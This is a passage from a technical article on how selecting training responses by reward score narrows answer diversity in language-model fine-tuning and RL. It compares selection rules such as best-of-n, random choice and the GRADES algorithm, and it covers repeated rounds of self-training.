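Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-type example, the divergence between the type shares before and after selection is 0.52 at n = 4 and 1.46 at n = 16. It can't exceed log 5, or 1.61, because type C can become at most five times as common as it was. For long responses that almost never repeat word for word, the formula is close to exact.

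However, a bound on KL divergence does not bound the loss of variety. Suppose scores vary within each type, and all three types have the same distribution of scores. Best-of-16 would still shift the distribution over complete responses by a KL divergence of about 1.84, because it would pick the better-written answers of each type, but the types' shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. The same value of n can therefore leave the mix of types unchanged or nearly eliminate two of them.

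### Exponential weighting

Exponential weights, described earlier as a softer alternative to a cut-off, aim for a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse this target by comparing two responses at a time:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

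Unlike in best-of-n, the size of the gap between scores matters here. If C scores 1.0, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8, the three-type example gives these shares:

| β | Type A | Type B | Type C | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 22% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 10% | 47% | 2.6 |
| 0.02 | 2% | under 0.1% | 98% | 1.1 |

At β = 0.02, exponential weighting narrows the data as much as best-of-16 does. Its advantage is that developers can adjust β. If they know the reward model can't reliably detect a gap of 0.1, they can choose a β at which that gap has little effect on the weights.

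Best-of-n also weights responses exponentially, but by rank. Under the acceptance rule that Anil and colleagues derive, a response at percentile F becomes nFⁿ⁻¹ times as common, which equals n exp((n − 1) log F). Here log F replaces the reward and n − 1 replaces 1/β, so going from 4 candidates to 16 is like dividing β by five. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approximation based on a response's win rate against the original model, with a strength that grows roughly in proportion to n.

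They also give the exact result when the score is only pass or fail. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor:

$$\frac{1-P_{\text{fail}}^{\,n}}{1-P_{\text{fail}}}$$

where P_fail is the chance that a single answer is wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. With ties broken at random, best-of-four gives 65% algebra, 22% geometry and 13% wrong answers, so the ratio stays at three to one, as with a verifier. If a reward model instead scores every algebraic solution slightly above every geometric one, the shares are 76%, 11% and 13%. The ratio is now about seven to one, but the share of wrong answers is the same. Ranking the correct answers reduced variety without making the training set any more accurate.

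### When selection increases variety

Selection can also make the answers more varied. Suppose there are only two types of answer, and the reward model scores higher the type that the fine-tuned model writes 10% of the time. The best of four responses is then of that type with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

| Candidates per prompt | Share of the preferred type | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|
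| 1 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 7 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 81% | 1.6 |
| 32 | 97% | 1.2 |

Variety peaks at seven candidates, where the two types are almost equally common. By 22 candidates, it has fallen back to its starting level, with the proportions of the two types swapped.

When there are two types of answer and the preferred type starts with a share p below one half, choosing the best of n candidates raises variety as long as (1 − p)ⁿ is greater than p. Variety rises with up to seven candidates when p is 20%, and with up to three when p is 30%. When p is 40%, even best-of-two selection lowers variety slightly, and if the preferred type already has a majority, any amount of selection lowers it.

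With three or more types, choosing the highest score can narrow the range of answers even when the preferred type is rare. In the first example, the preferred type, C, was the least common, but even best-of-two would reduce the effective number of types from 2.8 to 2.5, because B's decline reduces diversity more than C's growth increases it. Reward models also seem to prefer typical text, so the preferred type may seldom be rare in practice.

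### The gap between types and the spread within them

In practice, scores vary within each type, so a strong answer of a less favoured type can beat a weak answer of the favoured one. How often this happens depends on the gap between the types' average scores relative to the spread within each type. The table below shows the favoured type's share of the selected responses, assuming two equally common types whose scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

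| Gap between average scores | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| 1 standard deviation | 74% | 86% | 94% |
| 2 standard deviations | 87% | 98% | over 99% |

The larger the gap between the two types' average scores relative to the spread within each type, the more best-of-n selects answers by type instead of picking the better answers of both. The same reward model can therefore barely narrow the range of answers with one set of candidates and narrow it a lot with another. If the averages differ by 0.1 points and scores within each type have a standard deviation of 1, 54% of the answers that best-of-16 selects are of the favoured type. If the model's answers within each type are so alike that the standard deviation is only 0.1, the same gap raises that share to 86%.

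Larger pools make the training set less varied, even though each pool is more likely to contain every type of answer. In the three-type example, the chance that a pool contains all three is 36% with four candidates and 97% with sixteen. But best-of-n keeps only one answer from each pool, and a larger pool is more likely to include one of the favoured type.

Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*. If one type of answer accounts for nearly all of the very highest scores, then as the pool grows, training on the selected responses approaches training on that type alone. Keeping the top K instead of the single best doesn't prevent this if K stays fixed while the pool grows. Picking K candidates at random leaves each type's expected share unchanged for any pool size. Their fine-tuning experiments show a similar loss of diversity from selecting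 the highest scores.

The type with the best average score doesn't always meet the condition about the highest scores. As with the correct and incorrect answers in the previous section, a type with a lower average but more variable scores can make up most of the highest-scoring answers, so the favoured type can change as the pool grows. The narrowing can also level off. If high scores become rarer at the same exponential rate in both types, the ratio between the types stops changing once the pool is large. To know which case applies, researchers would need to look at a particular reward model's highest scores, not just its averages.

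Extra candidates also bring less and less improvement. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model. This limit is 80% for 4 candidates, 94% for 16 and 99% for 100. Going from 16 to 100 candidates can raise the win rate by about 5 points, while the favoured type in the table gains 7 or 8 points if the gap is between 0.5 and 1 standard deviations.

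### What fine-tuning does with the selected set

The next step is to train on the selected responses. If p is their distribution and q is the model's, the expected SFT loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, and the KL term is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT on the best-of-four responses therefore reproduces their shares of 40%, 1% and 59%. In this ideal case, all the narrowing comes from selection.

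*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* extends this to models that fit their data imperfectly. It measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match, and proves that

$$\left|C(p)-C(q)\right|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The best-of-16 data in the first example has a collision probability of 0.95 when two responses of the same type count as a match. A model within a KL divergence of 0.01 of that data must have a collision probability of at least 0.85, compared with 0.38 before selection, so its responses will also vary little in type.

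To test this on varied human data, the researchers fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the models had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as those of real respondents. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied. Fine-tuning therefore moved the models toward the variety of their training data, whether they started with less variety or more.

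With little data, a model can fit poorly enough to change the variety of its answers. Suppose two types of answer should each have a 50% share, but random errors produce a 60:40 split half the time and a 40:60 split the other half. Each type's average share is still 50%, but the collision probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Systematic errors can raise or lower it. One of the four survey models started close to the human level. On one survey, a small number of examples raised its collision probability to more than twice the human level, and further data brought it back down.

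Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) argue in *SED-SFT* that the cross-entropy loss itself often makes models concentrate too heavily on particular response patterns. They changed the loss to encourage diversity and report gains of 2.06 and 1.20 points for two models on mathematics after a later stage of RL. These results are compatible with the calculation above, because it assumes that the training data represents the whole target distribution, whereas a best-of-n dataset has only one response per prompt. A model that memorises that response will give nearly the same answer every time it sees the prompt, whichever rule chose the response. It can learn a mix of types only by generalising across similar prompts. Choosing responses at random preserves the original mix across those prompts, but best-of-n changes it before training begins.

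### Preference collapse in reinforcement learning

RL against a reward model can narrow the range of answers more severely. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it preference collapse when a model almost completely ignores minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a model trained only to maximise reward gives that response every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also describes distribution collapse as a flaw in the standard RL objective.

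Adding a KL penalty changes the optimum to the exponentially weighted distribution above. This keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, but also carries over the starting model's imbalances, even if the reward model is perfect. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of one response over another are the starting odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer it. If the starting odds are 80:20 and people prefer the same response 70:30, the trained model's odds are about 90:10. If the starting model gives a response almost no probability, so does the trained model, even if most people prefer that response.

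Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B. In most pairs, the starting model gave one response nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may be part of the reason, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. If so, the gap between two responses overstates how strongly the model favors one type of answer over another, because many different texts can express the same viewpoint.

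Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, so that an optimal model would produce each response at a rate matching the preference implied by its reward. This ruined a small model's writing when they applied it to all possible text, giving a perplexity above 2,300 compared with about 7 under the standard method. They therefore applied it only to responses to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. For Llama-2-7B, this version reduced the KL divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

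GX-Chen and colleagues show that common RL settings make the optimum itself narrow. They describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The worse response will never appear in practice, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the KL-regularised optimum can't collapse completely, because it gives some probability to everything the starting model could produce.

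When two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the starting model, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The researchers then adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave every sufficiently good answer the same probability. Many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, the method raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.96 under a standard RL algorithm to between 4.14 and 4.62, but diversity measured with embeddings didn't improve.

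A preserved starting ratio would explain a full collapse onto one number only if that ratio were already extreme. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training instead of its endpoint. They show that when a simple model learns by gradient ascent on expected reward, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

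$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have shares of 0.5 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 are wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers have an a of 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.10 − 0.06. The more common answer pulls further ahead even though the rewards are equal.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but a full collapse could take a very long time, because a approaches zero for correct answers as wrong answers become rare, which slows the drift. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back toward its starting value. The result therefore matters most for long training with a weak penalty or none.

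One round of selection followed by SFT has no such feedback. The developer fixes the training set before training begins, so a type's weight in the loss doesn't grow as the model learns to produce it. In the three-type example, training on best-of-four data pushes type C's share toward 59% and no further, unless the developer draws new candidates from the trained model and selects again.

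## How selection rules compare, and which ones keep variety

The calculations in the previous section imply that choosing the highest-scoring responses can narrow a training set, while choosing at random preserves the mix of answer types. Amin and colleagues tested this with four rules for keeping K of the N candidate responses to each prompt. The first picks at random, and the second picks the responses with the highest rewards. The third picks the responses that together best represent the pool, whatever their rewards. The fourth selects for both high reward and good coverage of the pool.

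### A simulation with three valid answers

The researchers began with an artificial problem in which they knew the correct distribution exactly. Each prompt is a list of five random numbers, and each response is a single number y. Every prompt has three equally common types of valid response, centred on f(x) − 1.5, f(x) and f(x) + 1.5, where

$$f(x)=\sin(2x_1)+0.5\,x_2$$

Responses of the same type vary with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The reward is −(y − f(x))², so it is highest for the middle type, although the outer two are just as valid.

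Each rule keeps 4 of 32 candidates. With these settings, the highest-reward rule takes all four from the middle type for about 99.8% of prompts. Random choice favours no type, but four random picks miss at least one of the three types for 56% of prompts. Although these misses balance out over many prompts, they add noise to training.

To measure both effects, Amin and colleagues compared the gradient from each rule's selection with the gradient from the full distribution. Random choice gave the right gradient on average, with some noise. The highest-reward rule gave the wrong gradient, and the error grew as the pool increased from 8 to 128 candidates. Its gradient pointed partly away from the correct one, so a small training step would have worsened the model's fit to the full set of valid answers. The quality-and-coverage rule was less noisy than random choice because it missed fewer types.

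The simulation confirms the mechanism under conditions that favour it. The same valid type always gets the higher reward, and the types are so far apart that a good outer answer never outscores a poor middle one.

### Fine-tuning a language model

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets with several responses per prompt. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They compared all four rules on two of the datasets, Gold (instruction following) and CodeContests (competitive programming).

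Gold supplied 800 training prompts with 64 candidates each. Every run had the same number of training steps, so a run with fewer responses repeated each one more often. The trained model then wrote 16 responses to each of 100 test prompts. Reference loss is the average loss per token on the dataset's own responses to the test prompts, so lower is better. Coverage is the similarity between each dataset response and the closest of the model's 16. Diversity is one minus the average similarity among the 16.

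| Rule, keeping 8 of 64 | Reference loss | Highest reward among 16 | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.462 | 8.42 | 0.803 | 0.296 |
| Highest reward | 1.509 | 11.66 | 0.797 | 0.239 |
| Most diverse | 1.465 | 8.33 | 0.802 | 0.328 |
| Quality and coverage | 1.472 | 10.43 | 0.794 | 0.285 |

Selecting the highest-reward responses produced the highest reward, the lowest diversity and the worst reference loss for every number of responses kept, from 1 to 16. A second reward model from the same series ranked the runs almost identically (rank correlation 0.94).

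Keeping more of the highest-scoring responses did not restore variety. Diversity was 0.259 with the top response per prompt and 0.240 with the top sixteen. With randomly chosen responses, it was 0.301 for one per prompt and 0.287 for sixteen, so training on a single random response left the model more varied than training on the sixteen highest-scoring ones. This fits the earlier point that a model can learn a mix of response types by generalising across prompts, provided the selection rule hasn't already changed the mix.

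The most-diverse rule produced more diversity than random choice only when the researchers kept eight or more responses per prompt. With two, it gave a diversity of 0.272, compared with 0.308 for random choice.

The quality-and-coverage rule gave up some reward to preserve diversity, and the balance depended on the number of responses per prompt (K). With two responses, it kept 88% of the highest-reward rule's gain in reward over random choice, but avoided only 30% of that rule's loss in diversity. With eight, it kept 62% of the gain and avoided 81% of the loss. Amin and colleagues also credit it with the best coverage, but this rests mainly on a score of 0.807 with sixteen responses, against 0.803 for random choice. With four or eight responses, its coverage was lower than that of random choice.

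### What the likelihood test rewards

Reference loss favours random selection by construction. The test responses come from the same source as the candidates, so a model that reproduces that source's distribution gets the lowest loss. In the previous section's example, the original model wrote three types of answer 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that matches those shares has an expected loss of 1.03 when predicting the type of a new answer from that source. A model that matches the best-of-four data has a loss of 2.01, mainly because it almost never produces type B. These losses depend only on how often each type appears, so they would be the same even if type B answers were useless.

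This matters for Gold because small open models, such as versions of Pythia, wrote its responses, as Amin and colleagues point out. A model can achieve a low reference loss by writing like a much weaker model. The highest-reward rule's worse loss may partly reflect better answers, and some of the variety it removed may have been among poor ones.

On CodeContests, the researchers ran the generated programs against tests, so this check doesn't depend on imitation. The table shows pass@16 as a percentage.

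| Rule | Pass@16, one kept | Pass@16, two kept | Pass@16, four kept | Diversity, two kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 17 | 13 | 0.323 |
| Highest reward | 15 | 19 | 15 | 0.362 |
| Most diverse | – | 16 | 15 | 0.307 |
| Quality and coverage | – | 13 | 12 | 0.372 |

At all three numbers of responses, the highest-reward rule scored at least as high as any other rule, and its outputs were more diverse than those from random choice. But the test set has only 100 problems, so each point is one problem, and a score of 17 has a sampling error of about four points. The results therefore don't establish that selecting by reward finds more solutions, though there is no sign that it finds fewer.

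The highest-reward rule's low diversity on Gold therefore doesn't generalize to every dataset. Selection can increase variety when the reward model prefers a type of response that is rare among the candidates, which may have happened on CodeContests. The diversity measure could also be misleading because it compares general-purpose text embeddings, and Amin and colleagues warn that these can differ for two programs that use the same algorithm. The quality-and-coverage rule had the most diverse programs by this measure and solved the fewest problems.

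Two-word variety rose slightly in one of Dong and colleagues' runs, which is also evidence against a general rule. But this measure can rise even when the answers to each prompt become more alike.

### How many responses to keep per prompt

A developer who can afford more data has to choose between new prompts and more responses to existing ones. Amin and colleagues derive a formula for this choice from the noise in the training loss. The loss on a training set is an estimate of the loss over all the prompts and responses the developer might have collected. With N prompts and K randomly chosen responses to each, the variance of that estimate for a fixed model is

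$$\text{Var}=\frac{V_x}{N}+\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

V_x is how much the average loss varies from prompt to prompt, and V_{y|x} is how much the loss varies among responses to the same prompt. Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding responses per prompt reduces only the second.

Suppose each prompt costs C_p and each response costs C_r, so that a budget B buys N = B/(C_p + KC_r) prompts. Substituting this into the variance gives

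$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{B}\left(V_x+\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{K}\right)\left(C_p+KC_r\right)$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on K. One is V_xC_rK, which grows because money spent on responses can't buy prompts. The other is V_{y|x}C_p/K, which shrinks because each prompt has more responses to average over. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$K^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

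On Gold, the ratio of the two variances was 0.751. If a new prompt costs ten times as much as a new response, K* is the square root of 7.51, or about 2.7. In practice K has to be a whole number:

| Responses kept per prompt | Variance relative to keeping one, same budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 1.02 |

Three responses per prompt is best, but two is nearly as good. Eight is slightly worse than one because it leaves the developer with far fewer prompts. In the fine-tuning experiments, the loss on Gold kept falling as the number of random responses per prompt rose to sixteen, and it was lower with sixteen than with one for all seven models tested. These results are consistent with the formula because those runs all used the same 800 prompts, so adding responses didn't reduce the number of prompts.

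Comparing the variances directly shows that keeping two responses is better than keeping one only if V_{y|x}/V_x is greater than 2C_r/C_p, which is 0.2 at the same cost ratio. A K* slightly above 1 is therefore not enough to justify keeping two. Gold and CodeContests exceed the threshold, with ratios of 0.751 and 1.102. One response is better for UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with preference ratings, and for the dialogue dataset Nectar, whose ratios are 0.136 and 0.122.

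The ratio also roughly indicated how much a second random response would help when the prompts stayed the same. Adding that response lowered the reference loss by 10.1% on CodeContests, 2.6% on Gold, 1.8% on Nectar and 1.3% on UltraFeedback. Four datasets are too few to show how reliable the prediction is. In the three-type simulation, where a prompt cost four times as much as a response, the formula gave 5.3, and test loss was lowest at about six to eight.

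A developer can estimate both variances from a small trial, for which Amin and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 prompts with 8 to 16 responses each. The responses have to be a random sample. If a developer measured only the highest-scoring ones and they were all alike, V_{y|x} would be small and following the formula would mean keeping just one, even if the rest of the pool was very varied. The formula describes noise in the loss of a fixed model, so K* isn't guaranteed to give the best model after training.

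### When similar prompts do the same job

Large training sets often contain many versions of the same question. If each version has one randomly chosen response, the model can still be trained on several types of answer to that question.

To test this, Amin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write MOSAIC-1K, a dataset of 1,000 themes, each with four rewordings of a prompt and four different responses to each rewording. Training on one prompt and one response per theme gave a reference loss of 1.691. Four different responses to one prompt lowered it to 1.622, and four rewordings with a different response to each lowered it to 1.616. With four rewordings and nearly identical responses, the loss was 1.630.

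Rewording prompts produced about 80% of the improvement even when the responses were nearly identical. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than distinct responses, such as practice with more wordings of the prompt. The researchers conclude that rewordings help only when they bring distinct responses, but their figures support a weaker claim.

Similar prompts preserve less variety when the developer selects responses by reward, because the reward model will probably score the same type of answer highest for every rewording.

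### Choosing for quality and coverage

The quality-and-coverage rule uses an algorithm called GRADES, short for Greedy Reward-Aware Diverse Subsetting. It chooses responses for one prompt at a time:

1. Rescale the reward scores so that the lowest in the pool becomes roughly 0 and the highest roughly 1. The rescaled score of response j is q_j.
2. If the pool is large, drop all but the highest-scoring candidates.
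3. Measure the similarity S_{ij} of every pair of responses on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Add the response that most increases the total value F of the kept set.
5. Repeat step 4 until the set has K responses.

The value of a kept set 𝒮 is

$$F(\mathcal{S})=\sum_i q_i^{\alpha}\,\max_{j\in\mathcal{S}}\left[q_j^{\alpha}S_{ij}\right]$$

For each candidate i in the pool, the formula finds the kept response that best represents it, meaning one that is both similar to i and good. It then adds up how well each candidate is represented, giving more weight to good candidates. The setting α controls how much quality matters. At α = 0, quality has no effect, which gives the most-diverse rule.

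Suppose the pool for the sky question contains the earlier four answers and an exact copy of the Rayleigh answer, and the developer wants to keep two. The invented similarities are 0.5 between the viewer's-side explanation and either the Rayleigh or the vague answer, 0.6 between the Rayleigh and vague answers, and 0.3 between the ocean answer and any other. GRADES picks the Rayleigh answer first at both α = 0 and α = 1. The table shows how much each remaining candidate would then add to F.

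| Candidate | Score | Rescaled score | Gain at α = 1 | Gain at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Rayleigh answer | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Viewer's-side explanation | 1.9 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "And stuff" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ocean reflection | −1.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

At α = 1, the second pick is the viewer's-side explanation, whereas taking the two highest scores would have kept both copies of the Rayleigh answer. At α = 0, the rule rewards only difference, so it can easily select an error. Here it picks the false claim about the ocean second, because that is the candidate least like the Rayleigh answer.

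GRADES is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest F possible with K responses. Adding a response to a set never increases F by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in that set. The guarantee holds for any function with this property that starts at zero and never decreases, as long as each step picks the best addition.

The guarantee applies only to F. It doesn't ensure that the trained model will be better or more varied, that the similarity measure separates real types of answer, or that the reward scores are right. It also doesn't cover candidates dropped in step 2, and a set that reaches 63% of the maximum can still miss a type. Amin and colleagues prove that every type gets one response before any gets a second, but only when α = 0, the similarity measure identifies the types perfectly, and K is at least as large as the number of types.

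Rescaling the scores within each pool also makes a candidate's quality depend on the other candidates. In the example, the viewer's-side explanation has a quality of 0.97 because the pool also contains much worse answers. If a developer removed the vague and ocean answers before running GRADES, the viewer's-side explanation would become the lowest-scoring candidate and its quality would fall to almost zero, although its score would still be only 0.1 below the highest. A fixed scale for the whole dataset would avoid this but would require comparing scores across prompts.

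Covering every type can also change the original mix. With the earlier shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, keeping one response of each type raises the rarest type's share from 20% to a third. A developer who knew the types could instead keep ten responses in a 5:3:2 ratio. Amin and colleagues prove that this proportional sampling leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes the noise that random choice adds by missing types. GRADES only approximates proportional sampling, because in practice nobody has labelled the types.

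The quality weight α also did not give smooth control over the tradeoff between diversity and reward. With eight responses per prompt on Gold, raising α from 0 to 0.25 lowered diversity from 0.328 to 0.293 and raised the highest reward among 16 outputs from 6.63 to 9.48. Raising α further to 2 lowered both, with diversity falling to 0.278 and the highest reward to 7.81.

### Keeping several verified answers

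*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier to select training responses for models that write GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The verifier compiles each candidate, compares its output with a reference program's and measures its speed. It also rejects programs that pass the main calculation to an existing library.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers fine-tuned on only the best verified program for each prompt, and the entropy of the model's output fell to about a tenth of its value before fine-tuning. In the previous section's three-type example, the same drop would reduce the effective number of types from 2.8 to 1.1. This was a problem for the next stage, RL, because the model needs to try different approaches to learn which work best.

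Cheng and colleagues therefore changed the rule. They cluster all the verified programs for a prompt by features such as code structure, the number of kernels and how each program uses memory. They keep representatives from each cluster, four to eight programs per prompt in total, and train on a random one in each pass through the data. These features suit the task better than text embeddings because two programs that divide the work differently actually use different approaches.

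The evidence for the new rule is weaker than the evidence against the old one. Cheng and colleagues say that the new rule reduces the collapse in entropy but give no figure, and their ablation removes the whole stage instead of comparing the two rules. Without the stage, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 82.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, and 75.1% of its attempts succeeded. With the stage, these rates were 84.8% and 79.4%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 7.5 points to 5.4, so the model's attempts may have become more alike even under the new rule, although a more competent model would also have a smaller gap.

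The cause of the collapse in the preliminary experiment is also uncertain. The experiment used only one response per prompt and chose it by rank, and either could have reduced the entropy. Fine-tuning on one randomly chosen verified program per prompt would separate the two effects. On Gold, a single random response preserved diversity about as well as sixteen did, which suggests that the ranking caused the collapse, but kernel programming may be different.

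Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions to geometry problems, using either every eligible solution that reached the correct number or only the one that a trained verifier scored highest. Keeping every such solution gave an accuracy of 60.10% on easy and medium problems in one run and 55.70% in another. The paper gives no result for keeping only the highest-scoring one, so it doesn't show which rule is better. A single comparison would prove little anyway, since two runs of the same recipe differed by 4.4 points.

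A rule that combined verifier scores with variety gave the most consistent gains. For each hard training problem, Yue and Qu grouped the correct solutions by source and length, then took the highest-scoring solution from each group in turn until they had four. For easier problems, they kept the two highest-scoring solutions. The trained model solved 81.88% of the hard test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 79.35% for an earlier version. But the earlier version had learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the selection rule was not the only difference.

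Solving a problem once in 16 attempts helps a user only if something can identify the correct attempt. On a harder set of geometry problems, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. But accuracy barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%, when the system chose one answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. Variety is more useful in programming, where tests can identify the one program that works.

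A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee a valid solution. Yue and Qu had another AI model examine one solution with the correct answer for each of 195 problems. It judged only 12 properly supported, and human reviewers agreed on all 20 verdicts they checked. The sample isn't representative of all solutions with correct answers, and about 12% of the rejections involved details of the diagram that the text didn't fully specify. Still, a rule that keeps every solution with the right answer may keep varied mistakes as well as varied methods.

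### Other ways to protect variety

Variety may be worth more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. *SPARQ* (2025), a method for generating mathematics problems and their solutions, found that filtering for quality improved results on problems similar to the training data, while filtering for diversity helped with different ones. This evidence is indirect, because *SPARQ* used difficulty as its measure of quality and filtered whole problems rather than responses to a single prompt. Still, it suggests that the Gold and CodeContests results could miss a benefit of variety, since their test problems came from the same datasets as the training data.

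A simpler alternative to GRADES is to remove every candidate below a quality threshold, cluster the rest and keep one response from each cluster. For the sky question, a threshold of 1.0 removes the vague and ocean answers, and clustering can then separate the Rayleigh answer from the explanation from the viewer's side. This method uses the reward model mainly to reject bad answers, which it does better than ranking good ones.

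The method fails if the threshold is too high or the reward model is biased against a whole type of response. A threshold of 1.95, for example, removes the viewer's-side explanation before clustering begins. The number of clusters also matters, because too few will merge different types and too many will split a common type into several clusters, giving it extra places in the training set.

A developer can also change the loss instead of the data. Chen and colleagues' SED-SFT, for example, adds a term that encourages diversity. This can help keep a model from concentrating too heavily on the responses it sees, but it can't replace a type of answer that selection has removed. The probability shifted away from those responses may also go to bad text, as happened with Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus before they restricted it.

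Any method that relies on general text similarity can count irrelevant material as variety. Suppose two candidates give the same Rayleigh explanation, but one ends with a remark about sunscreen and the other with a fact about whales. If the explanation and the unrelated ending contribute equally to each embedding, the candidates' similarity falls from 1 to about 0.5. Their Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, rises from 1 to about 1.75, even though the second answer would teach a reader nothing more about the sky.

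A reward model may not catch this if the extra sentence barely lowers the score or if the model favours longer responses. Comparing only the parts that address the prompt would be safer. For code, a developer can compare the algorithms or how the programs run. For explanations, a judge could list the relevant points in each response, and the selection rule could then measure how much those lists differ.

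## What happens when selection is repeated over many rounds

Most of the calculations so far cover a single round of selection. In pipelines such as RAFT and *Llama 2*, the model fine-tuned in one round generates the candidates for the next, so each round starts with a range of responses that the previous round has already narrowed.

If fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of selected responses, t rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as one round of best-of-nᵗ. If a single candidate scores no higher than y with probability F(y), the best of n candidates scores no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. After fine-tuning, F(y)ⁿ is the probability for a single response from the new model, and a second round raises it to the power n again. Two rounds of best-of-four are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and five rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024.

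In the earlier example, the starting model writes answer types A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the reward model ranks B last. After one round of best-of-four, B's share is 0.8%. With 10,000 such prompts, the second round's 40,000 candidates include about 320 B answers, but B wins only if all four candidates for a prompt are B, so the second training set almost certainly contains none. By the third round, the candidates almost certainly contain none either. If the developer then switched to a reward model that ranked B first, there would be no B answers for it to select.

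*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* points out that a language model can in principle give some probability to any reasonable text, so B is not strictly impossible. A developer could recover it by prompting for it or sampling from an earlier model, but the loop itself won't bring it back.

Even when responses are chosen at random, some types can still disappear over many rounds. If a training set has N similar prompts with one random response each, chance multiplies the probability that two responses differ in type by an average of 1 − 1/N per round. With 10,000 prompts the loss is negligible, but with 20 the probability falls by about 40% in ten rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how a language model's outputs eventually collapse to a single outcome if no round includes real data.

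### The theorem on retraining with curated outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a model generates K candidates and a judge keeps one. The judge chooses candidate x_k with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Unlike best-of-n, it sometimes keeps a lower-scoring candidate. The next model learns the distribution of the kept responses, which gives the update

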